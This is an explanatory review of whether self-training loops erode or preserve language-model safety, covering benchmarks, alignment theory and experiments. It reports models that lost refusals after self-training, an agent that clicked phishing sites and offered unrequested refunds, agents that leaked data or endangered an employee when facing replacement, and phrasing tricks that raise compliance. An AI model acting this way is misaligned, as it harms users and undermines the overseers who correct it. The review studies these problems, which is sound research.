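# Does self-improvement in capability change a language model's safety?

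## How models train on their own signal, and how their safety is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). It writes by repeatedly drawing a token according to those probabilities. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine the probabilities, and training adjusts these weights. Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a *base model*, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse them. Further training on sample conversations, and on comparisons between better and worse answers, produces an *instruction-tuned model*, which does what users ask but usually refuses harmful requests.

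People used to supply most of the exercises, answers and marks for that further training. Increasingly, the model supplies some of them. A *self-generated training signal* is any training data, label or reward that comes from the model being trained and not from people or a stronger model. In a *self-training loop*, the model produces such a signal, is updated, and then produces the next signal. Developers mostly use self-training to get better reasoning, better code or more capable agents. The training doesn't aim to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and the dispute is over what happens to refusals during it. *Safety drift* means any change in such behaviour, up or down, during training that aims at something else.

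### What one update does

Suppose a model gets a maths question and writes several answers. Each answer receives a number, its reward, and the update shifts the weights slightly so that high-reward answers become more probable. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, write the step as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(y, y^*)]$$

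Here θ stands for the weights, x for the question, y for an answer drawn from the model, y* for the reference answer, r for the reward and η for the step size. The bracketed part is the average reward over the answers the model would give, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of change that raises this average fastest. The formula does not account for why an answer earned its reward. The same weights produce both arithmetic and refusals, so training on one can disturb the other.

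A reward is *checkable* when a program can compute it, by comparing two numbers or running code against its tests. Training on checkable rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Many training recipes include a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting behaviour. Training then maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities differ from their starting values. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the known solution: each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. A small β therefore restrains the model very little. With β at 1, an answer worth one point gains a factor of about 2.7 over an answer worth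 nothing, while with β at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000.

Their version measures distance from the model as it was one step earlier, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. The formula also measures distance only on the training questions. If a model is practising sums, the formula directly penalizes changes in how it does sums, but it penalizes changes in how the model responds to a request for a bomb recipe only indirectly, if at all.

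### Four kinds of loop

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model sets its own programming exercises and solves them, and Python checks the answers. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input. Python runs the program and records the output as the correct answer. The system discards the exercise if the program crashes, uses a package from a list of risky ones, or gives different results on two runs. As solver, the model sees part of the exercise and has to supply the missing output, a suitable input, or the program itself. The only example the researchers provided was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they remark that the loop could have started without it.

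For example, to pose the question "what do the multiples of 3 from 1 to 20 add up to?", the proposer writes a program that adds multiples of 3 up to a given limit and picks 20 as the input. Python runs the program and returns 63. Suppose the solver tries eight times and answers 63 three times, 45 four times (stopping at 15) and 84 once (running on to 21). Each correct answer scores 1 point. Each wrong answer loses half a point, or a whole point if the format is broken too. The proposer scores one minus the solver's success rate, which is 1 − 3/8 = 5/8 here, but scores nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. An exercise the solver gets right once in eight tries therefore earns the proposer more than one it gets right half the time, and this rewards the proposer for keeping the exercises hard. This training raised the average maths scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and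 15.2 points, though they had practised only on code.

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) trains a model without using correct answers. Zuo and colleagues took questions written by people, from maths competitions and other tests, and withheld the solutions. The model answers each question 64 times, and a program finds the most frequent answer. Under this *majority-vote reward*, every response that matches that answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. Of the same eight answers, the most frequent is 45, which is wrong. The four responses that gave it earn 1, the three correct ones earn 0, and the update pushes the model towards the mistake.

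A 7-billion-parameter maths model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard American competition, even though the majority vote that supplied its training labels was often wrong. Zuo and colleagues call their explanation "Lucky Hit": wrong answers usually differ from one another, so most of them fail to match a wrong label and correctly earn nothing. Suppose a model gives eight answers, two of which agree on a wrong number, while the other six all differ and one of them is correct. The vote picks the wrong number, but the five other wrong answers correctly earn nothing, so five of the eight rewards are right. On AIME the vote initially found the correct answer for only 37% of questions, while 92% of the rewards were correct. Most of that 92% must be zeros given to wrong answers, which makes the figure less impressive than it sounds, but it was evidently enough to learn from. The method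 should do worst where a model makes the same mistake consistently, and the gains did shrink on harder material. A smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest fifth of one maths test's difficulty scale and 17 on the hardest.

Open-ended requests, such as writing a cover letter, have no single correct answer to check against, so Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model judge its own answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written instruction examples and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each round that followed, a second, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four answers to each and scored them out of five against a rubric. Training then raised the probability of the best answer relative to the worst. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4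 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%.

The rubric gives points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none for declining. A model that applied it literally would rank a polite refusal of a harmful request near the bottom, though a model that has learned some caution elsewhere might not.

*Self-distillation* trains a model without a separate grader. Ordinary distillation trains a student model to match a teacher, and, as *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) notes, it generally needs a teacher stronger than the student. In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees the question and a hint, while the student sees only the question. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, so the model learns to answer without the hint as it would have answered with it. Shenfeld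 and colleagues show why this can work: a model picked the right software tool in 42% of cases without a worked example and in 100% with one.

The hint may be a demonstration, as in that experiment; the correct answer to a maths problem, as in the method that *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* examines; or feedback from the environment, as in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies what happens over many rounds, when each updated student becomes the next teacher.

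The term "self-improvement" somewhat overstates what these methods do, because few of them work without outside information. Absolute Zero comes close, but it relies on Python to check answers. TTRL uses questions written by human examiners. The self-judging model needs seed data and a rubric that people wrote, and a useful hint in self-distillation usually contains knowledge the student lacked. This outside information corrects errors only in what it covers. Running Python will catch every wrong sum, but apart from the list of risky packages, it doesn't check whether a program should be written at all.

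### How answers become a safety score

Developers want models to have both *helpfulness*, which is doing what a user legitimately asks, and *harmlessness*, which is not causing or assisting harm, but these goals conflict. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. The paper calls the milder form of this problem exaggerated safety, though the more common term is *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless requests. For example, when asked where to buy a can of coke, one version of Llama 2 declined to help with illegal drugs. With its original standing instructions, that model fully refused 38% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. The test also contains 200 unsafe prompts, so a model cannot pass by agreeing to everything.

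XSTest is old, and *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) warns that it may be too easy for strong models. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) offers a newer set of 580 safe and unsafe prompts, plus longer conversations. Any refusal score has to be accompanied by a test of this kind, because otherwise a model that simply refuses more requests of every kind would appear safer.

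For harmful requests, three benchmarks matter most here, and they do not count the same thing.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories. A judge, a small Mistral model trained on human verdicts, labels each reply as a fulfilment or a refusal based only on its content. A reply that apologises and then gives the instructions is therefore a fulfilment, and one that says "Sure, here is my response" but provides nothing further is a refusal. The *compliance rate* is the share of replies labelled as fulfilments, so a higher rate means a less safe model. The judge's agreement with people was 81% on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, slightly higher than that of GPT-4o without extra training.

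The weakness of the compliance rate is that it combines categories ranging from child-related crimes to legal advice, which nearly every model gives. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the requests, or about 130, but the rate alone doesn't show how many of those replies were dangerous. The rate also depends on how the requests are presented. Putting the same requests in technical terms raised compliance by 8 to 19 points across eight models, and leaving out the formatting marks around the user's message raised it by 7 to 30 points for Llama 2 and Gemma. Results from two papers may therefore not be comparable even if both use the same 440 requests.

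StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built from 313 forbidden prompts, grades the quality of the help. (A jailbreak is a trick for getting past a model's refusals.) A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a five-point scale that runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

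A refusal scores 0. A reply with top marks for being specific and middling marks for being convincing scores (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. The formula combines willingness and ability by design, which makes sense for measuring how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. It is awkward for self-improving models, because a model that has become more knowledgeable can score higher without being any more willing to help.

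*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate whether a model complies with a harmful request from how well it carries the request out. It counts a reply as harmful if the model clearly attempted the harmful task, even if the resulting code would not run. The *attack success rate* is the number of such replies divided by the number of test prompts, and the "attack" can be as simple as asking outright. The benchmark covers 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them involving images, and a specially trained Llama 2 13B model does most of the judging. Mazeika and colleagues found that under older scoring by matching phrases, the permitted length of the reply could shift the result by up to 30%, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens.

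Later researchers have not always kept to such settings. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, allowed replies of 4,096 tokens on HarmBench and reported a "safe rate", where higher is safer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the SORRY-Bench judge but ran the StrongREJECT rubric on Qwen3 14B instead of the model its designers used. These differences don't invalidate before-and-after comparisons within one paper, but they make comparisons between papers less reliable.

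Studies also differ in their starting models. The main Absolute Zero runs began from base models, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues began from models that already refused the prompts used in training. A base model has not been trained to refuse, so the loss of refusal training cannot explain a fall in its safety score, as it might for an instruction-tuned model.

### Refusal and alignment

These benchmarks measure *safety behaviour*, which is how a model acts in tests, mainly whether it refuses harmful requests and avoids harmful actions. *Alignment* is broader and concerns whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations no test covers.

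Shao and colleagues give examples of unsafe behavior that a refusal benchmark would miss. They describe a customer-service agent that learns from its records that refunds are correlated with good ratings and starts offering refunds nobody requested. They also observed a computer-using agent that avoided phishing websites before self-training and clicked on them afterwards. Neither case involves a harmful request, so a model could refuse all 440 SORRY-Bench prompts and still do both.

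The reverse confusion also occurs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues put "misalignment" in their title, but they measured compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT. A model that starts complying with such requests has a serious safety failure, but a compliance rate doesn't show whether the model has also acquired different aims.

Researchers hold four views on how these loops affect safety. The first, represented by Shao and colleagues, is that self-training gradually and unintentionally erodes it. The second is that training on checkable tasks leaves safety roughly unchanged. The third is that models can use the same kind of loop to become safer if the loop rewards safety, as in the self-play of *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The fourth is that the main danger is the reward itself, which may teach a model to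 work out what the grader rewards and produce that, even when its users and developers don't want it.

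## Why greater capability does not guarantee alignment, and the case that it helps

All four views depend on how capability relates to alignment. If a model that reasons better also tends to behave better, self-training on maths should do little harm to safety and might improve it. If the two are independent, a self-training loop could make a model far more capable while its responses to harmful requests get better or worse. People argued about this long before self-training loops existed, partly because they used the word "alignment" to mean different things.

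### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the standard argument against assuming that intelligence brings good goals. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Such an AI could get better at planning the count without gaining a reason to stop.

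Bostrom argues that an agent could plan very well and still lack whatever faculty grasps moral truths. This is his reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and be moved by them. His example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who doesn't care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants. The reply works because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, which makes his thesis hard to refute but also limits what follows from it.

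Bostrom's thesis rules out only the inference that a model is safe because it got better at maths. It doesn't imply anything about how likely any combination of capability and goals is. Bostrom notes that his claim is about logical possibility, not how easy it would be to give an AI a particular goal. People of any height could in principle have feet of any size, but tall people usually have bigger feet. Similarly, pretraining on human writing might make some pairings of capability and goals much more common than others. Bostrom also suggests that one way to predict an AI's goals is to ask what competent designers would have built into it.

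### What the reward leaves open

A second argument concerns training directly. Suppose models A and B give identical answers to 100 maths questions and get 80 right. Asked how to build a bomb, A refuses and B explains. If only the maths earns reward, both average 0.8. In symbols, the average reward is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x, y)]$$

where D is the set of training questions, π is the model, and the other symbols mean what they did in the update formula. Requests outside D appear nowhere in the formula. If A and B behave alike on everything in D, they earn the same reward whatever they do elsewhere. More maths questions wouldn't separate them, and neither would a more accurate answer checker.

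Adding the bomb request to the training set, with one point for refusing, separates the two models, because A now averages 81/101 and B 80/101. But a model C that refuses this exact wording and answers a paraphrase would tie with A. Safety data reduce the range of models that fit the reward, but no finite list of requests narrows it to a single model.

The argument shows only that the reward doesn't protect refusals, not that they must disappear. Training starts from particular weights and changes them in small steps, rather than picking at random among all the models with the same score. A model that refused at the start may well refuse at the end, depending on how much the weight changes made for the scored tasks also affect refusals, which rely on the same weights.

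*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier training can affect which values a model learns when its later training data fit more than one. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, on documents about a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to valuing affordable things, and the other's to valuing American things. Both copies then trained on the same sample chats expressing the cheese preferences. The first came to favour cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. The experiment used sample chats rather than rewards, but the chats left the same kind of gap in what the model was taught to value. The result is also somewhat reassuring, because the researchers filled that gap deliberately.

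### The sharp left turn

Soares's 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem* argues that capabilities generalise better than alignment. He expects that some AI will eventually work well in fields far beyond its training, such as bioengineering, but that its good behaviour will not carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, because those lessons are useful everywhere. He compares capability to a well that systems slide into once training pushes them far enough. A system could use its thinking for many different goals, and he sees no comparable well that would pull it towards what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted at length in Byrnes (2025), *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, argues that training corrects false beliefs because they produce wrong predictions, but a bad goal that happens to fit the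 training cases produces no error to correct. Soares adds that a capable system would find reasons to work around some of its safety training. For example, a system that has learned to accept being switched off could work out that it achieves very little while off.

The main evidence that greater capability does not guarantee alignment is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but when humans became clever enough to understand this, they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented contraception. This is a single case, and people dispute both what it shows and how closely it resembles AI training. Byrnes, who leans towards pessimism, thinks evolution is a poor match for AI training. He prefers the analogy of a designer who gives humans their drives and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. He grants that developers can watch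 their systems much more closely than that, but doubts they will keep up once systems learn by themselves.

Soares says that a sharp left turn doesn't require an AI to improve itself. Byrnes's version is closer to self-training. He argues that open-ended learning requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. In formal maths, a proof checker can do the selecting without human help, but no such program can check whether an outcome is morally good. As the system learns, it also discovers options that its safety training never covered. Absolute Zero does all three steps on a small scale, using Python for the selection.

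Soares's argument is very hard to test in advance. He expects models to improve on alignment measures before the turn and warns that this will create a false sense of security. He also admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He may be right, but because his theory fits both good and bad test results, it offers little help in predicting what happens when a 7-billion-parameter model trains on arithmetic.

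### The case that alignment generalises further

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, starts from the same worry about self-improving systems but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues mainly that judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and small children know what they want well before they can get it. When developers train a model on human preferences, the part that scores answers is often a small addition to a much larger language model, yet it works fairly well. A judge can also handle uncertainty by assuming that anything unfamiliar is bad, but a planner has to explore in order to succeed.

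Millidge also argues that models learn about human values with almost no extra effort, because people write about their values constantly and pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write. This is a good partial answer to Bostrom, who thought in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values. Knowing what humans value no longer looks like the hard part of alignment for a system that learns from human text.

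However, a model that understands what people want may not pursue it. Soares replies that people can understand genetic fitness without wanting to maximise it, and a model that can label a request as harmful might still fulfil it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that the main obstacle isn't that AIs will misunderstand what their supervisors want. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "alignment". Millidge mostly means the ability to judge outcomes, while Soares means what the system pursues.

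In self-training, a model's understanding of values affects its behaviour only if the training turns the model's judgement into a reward. The self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues does this, so that understanding could shape the model's behaviour if the rubric covered harm. Absolute Zero does not, so the model's moral knowledge has no role. Millidge warns that a model that trains hard against a weaker judge may find answers that the judge wrongly scores as good. This warning applies to the self-rewarding loop.

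Experimental evidence now supports the view that understanding helps. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested models in the role of a company's email agent. The agent discovers that the company may replace it and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The researchers first trained the models on documents explaining the principles they should follow, and then on short conversations showing those principles in use. Harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B, and neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. Explaining the rules also did more than adding detail to them to reduce how often Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harm. It did so in 20% of cases after training on bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations of why the rules existed.

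*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, provides the best evidence that good behaviour can generalise. They trained two models with equal computing power, but replaced 5% of one model's usual data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. That model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. When the added conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of reward hacking in code.

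This small intervention generalised impressively, but it worked by rewarding good behaviour, and the comparison model, which had just as much training without that reward, did worse. The result therefore supports Millidge against Soares on how far alignment training generalises, at least in current models, but it doesn't support the idea that capability training alone brings alignment.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes closer to testing that idea. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model, on maths, coding and question answering, with no safety training. During reinforcement learning, its scores improved on every chat-based alignment test except one about blackmail. Its scores on multiple-choice tests stayed flat or fell slightly, and the trends on agent tests varied. So training for capability can raise some alignment scores.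 But some of these tests require careful reasoning about difficult trade-offs, and a better reasoner would probably score higher on them even if it were no better aligned. The model also had no refusal training to lose, so the result doesn't show how the same training would affect an instruction-tuned model.

The same experiment offers less encouraging evidence about teaching values through documents. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers gave one copy of the model stories about well-behaved AIs and another copy stories about badly behaved ones. The two copies were about equally aligned on most of the chat and agent tests. Li and colleagues had much more success with documents, possibly because they followed them with conversations that showed the intended behaviour, whereas OpenAI followed its stories with maths and code.

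### Whether safety scores rise with capability

If capability helped alignment in general, more capable models should score better on safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested this on the models of the time. It combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. It then measured how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the paper treated anything below 40% as low.

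| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with three kinds of jailbreak | Resisting attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
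| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the benchmarks they studied mostly tracked capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present the higher scores as safety progress, which they call "safetywashing". The benchmarks on which more capable models did worse matter more here. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, but they flattered users more and were somewhat easier to jailbreak. They also did worse on WMDP, which tests for hazardous knowledge, but that result is almost automatic, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology. Ren and colleagues suggest distinguishing tests of moral knowledge from tests of behaviour, though they warn against relying on this distinction without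 measuring how each benchmark relates to capability.

Those models are now old, but later work finds a similarly mixed pattern. *PropensityBench (2025)*, which tests how readily agents turn to dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and user-rated general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the top models for quality but among the worst for safety.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of models released in 2024 and 2025 on two standard knowledge exams with their behaviour. Knowledge correlated at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Expanding the second comparison from 21 models to 40 shrank the correlation to −0.16, but the estimates were too uncertain to show whether the relationship had really changed. The paper had already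 found small samples unreliable, since an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, vanished among eighteen.

They also found that equally knowledgeable models from different developers differed in safety. After adjusting for capability, they estimated the effect of the developer at 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks, on a scale where 1 would mean that the developer explained all the remaining differences in rank. There were few models per developer, but the results suggest that how developers train their models matters a good deal for safety.

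*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons, covering 53 models and 56 benchmarks. It again found that several kinds of safety benchmark, including those for ethics and bias, track capability more closely than they track each other. It also found that benchmarks scored by a judge model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. SORRY-Bench, StrongREJECT and HarmBench all rely on judge models, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than it appears.

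All four studies compare different models, while a self-training loop changes one model over time. Developers of more capable models may also do more safety training, so a correlation near zero could result from two strong effects that cancel out. We can't tell from these figures how a loop affects safety, but they are a good reason to test a model's behaviour before and after training instead of its knowledge of ethics.

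### Improving through data

Supervising AIs Improving AIs, a research agenda from around the time of GPT-4, focuses on self-improvement loops. Pope, who set it out with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, says an AI can improve itself or its successor by improving either the training algorithm, which includes the model's architecture, or the training data. All three tentatively consider improving the data riskier.

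Their first reason is that a model gets most of its behaviour from its data, while architecture changes tend not to affect its values. A new way of processing text might make a model learn faster, but there is little reason to expect it to make the model more hostile. Their second reason is that language models were already good at selecting and rewriting data when they were still poor at AI research, which made the data route more urgent. This reason weakens as models get better at research. Their third is that existing safety training would probably still work on a new architecture after some adjustment.

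The first reason seems the strongest, and it applies to every loop described earlier, since none of them changes the architecture.

Pope's main example of a risk is a model that cleans its own training data by deleting texts it finds implausible. If it is slightly prejudiced against some group, it will delete too many favourable texts about that group, and the next model will learn a stronger prejudice. Suppose favourable and hostile texts start equal in number, and each round deletes a tenth of the remaining favourable ones. After five rounds, the favourable share has fallen from 50% to about 37%, even if the prejudice never grows. Any mild preference could build up in the same way, including one for compliance. Pope also worries that words may gradually change their meaning when a model learns mostly from its own text, which would make written instructions less reliable for controlling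 it.

These were possible mechanisms, and the agenda included no measurements of how often they occur. It did identify a gap in ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to behave well in a single exchange but doesn't usually teach it to stay well-behaved through many rounds of learning from itself.

### What the dispute predicts for self-training

If a loop rewards only correct sums or working code, we can't predict from the missing safety reward alone whether safety will rise, fall or stay the same. The outcome should depend heavily on the starting model and the training method. If refusals declined in nearly every such loop, the missing reward alone wouldn't explain it, and researchers would have to find out what else was causing the decline.

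Soares's prediction is mostly about systems that go far beyond their training, so a small model that still refuses harmful requests after a few rounds of maths training is no evidence against it. If the model stops refusing them, that is only weak evidence for the prediction.

Millidge's view is easier to test. If the ability to judge harm is as robust as he thinks, a self-trained model should still recognise harmful requests even if it has begun to comply with them. Researchers could ask the model to label a set of requests before and after training, and separately send it the same requests to see whether it complies. If the labels stay accurate while compliance rises, the model can still judge harm, and a training loop could reward it for acting on its own labels. If the labels become less accurate too, any loop that relies on the model's own judgement becomes unreliable, because the model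 can no longer detect its own mistakes.

Given Pope's concern, the number of rounds matters, especially when the model writes or selects its own data. A change too small to notice after one round could be large after ten, so a single before-and-after comparison might miss it.

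## The view that self-training wears safety away

Some researchers think that a model training on its own signal tends to become less safe, even when nobody intends it and the training data contain nothing harmful. The main evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, who tested models before and after three kinds of self-training and found that safety fell in all three. They call such unintended results "misevolution", and they also apply the term to agents that rewrite their memory, tools or working procedures but not their weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, arguing that a group of AI agents learning only from each other cannot stay safe.

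### Safety before and after self-training

Shao and colleagues compared four Absolute Zero models, released by Zhao and colleagues, with the models they started from. Two started from general Qwen2.5 models and two from Qwen2.5-Coder models, which specialise in programming. The researchers gave the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, 300 from HEx-PHI and about 21,300 from SALAD-Bench, all without jailbreaks. They also gave the coder models 160 requests for malicious code from RedCode-Gen. The table gives the share of replies judged safe for the first three benchmarks and the share of requests refused for RedCode-Gen, so higher numbers are safer on all four.

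| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

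Every safety score fell. The smaller coder model went from refusing about 50 of the 160 malicious coding requests to refusing one, while its score on a standard maths test rose from 54.0% to 72.6%.

Some of these falls are too small to mean much individually. The first HarmBench result amounts to 18 requests out of 400, and a different 400 might have shown no difference. SALAD-Bench is more convincing because it is so large that even its smallest fall, 5.7 points, means about 1,200 more unsafe answers. The RedCode-Gen result is dramatic but easy to misread, because a model that responds to a request for a virus with useless code has stopped refusing without producing a virus.

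Zhao and colleagues had also noticed a warning sign. The model they trained from Llama 3.1 8B occasionally wrote disturbing reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". In their example, the model was setting itself a programming exercise and wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. This evidence is anecdotal, and the training loop rewards the proposer for exercises that the solver usually gets wrong, so the model may just have been describing its task in an unpleasant way.

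The second method, AgentGen, uses language models to create simulated environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on worked examples of those tasks. Shao and colleagues tested a version that started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and found it less safe than the original model on Agent-SafetyBench, which has 2,000 test cases in 349 simulated environments.

The third, SEAgent, trains an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing. A "curriculum generator" sets it harder tasks as it improves. Its success rate rose from 13.0% to 40.5% on tasks in a code editor and from 4.4% to 31.8% in a word processor. Shao and colleagues then ran the agent on 140 risky tasks from the RiOSWorld benchmark. The share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For phishing websites, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. Unsafe completions increased in eight of the ten categories,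 stayed at zero in one and fell in one. The figures for each category are rough because the categories average only 14 tasks.

Greater skill could account for some of this. An agent that got better at using a word processor would complete more unsafe tasks with it, even if it were no more willing to do harm. But GPT-4o, used as a judge, also classified the agent's intentions as unsafe more often after training in most categories. Shao and colleagues report that the original agent explicitly refused some harmful requests that the trained agent carried out. When a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media, the trained agent opened an image editor and started the task.

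### A gradual decline

Shao and colleagues reran Absolute Zero on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 training steps and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps to see when safety declined. The safe rate trended downwards throughout. This makes it less likely that the released models were less safe only because training happened to stop at a bad step, and it fits Pope's concern about small changes that build up over many rounds. The rerun doesn't show where the decline would stop. Developers would have a reason to train for longer, because Zhao and colleagues found that their 7- and 14-billion-parameter coder models kept improving on coding exercises after 200 steps.

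Shao and colleagues then looked for the cause, using the smaller coder model. They inspected the exercises and solutions it had produced and found ordinary programming, with nothing explicitly harmful. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate all the correct solutions from the self-play run, without using rewards. The copy's safe rate was 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-play and 70.5% for the original model.

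The paper concludes that "optimization pressure", the pressure to get better at the task, may be a primary cause of the drop in safety. The experiment supports this only weakly. Removing the reward made safety worse, so reinforcement learning seems to have done less damage than plain imitation. The two kinds of training may also have changed the weights by different amounts, and the comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of the training objective. But the experiment does show that training on correct answers to harmless coding exercises can be enough to lower a model's safe rate by 18 points.

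The study also leaves open whether it matters that the model wrote the exercises itself. Testing that would take a second run with the same training method and exercises written by people. Other researchers had already found that fine-tuning on harmless human-written data can weaken refusals, and some have found that training on checkable rewards leaves safety roughly unchanged. Shao and colleagues have good evidence that safety can decline during self-training, but much less evidence that self-training is worse than other training on the same kind of task.

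Shao and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by training the smallest general model, after its self-training, on 1,000 pairs of answers from a safety dataset so that it would favour the safer answer in each pair. Its safe rate on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of the original 64.0%. They call this insufficient, though it recovered 13 of the 18 lost safe responses with little data. Testing the repair on the coder models would have been more important, because those models had lost nearly all their refusals of malicious coding requests. The repair also relied on an outside dataset, so the model was no longer improving entirely by itself.

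### Did the models have any safety to lose?

All four Absolute Zero models in the table began as base models, with little or no refusal training to lose. Their starting safety scores may be respectable because a base model can ramble or continue the question instead of answering it, and HarmBench would count such a reply as safe. Self-training could make such a model better at answering questions in general, which would lower its safe rate even if it had never been avoiding harm.

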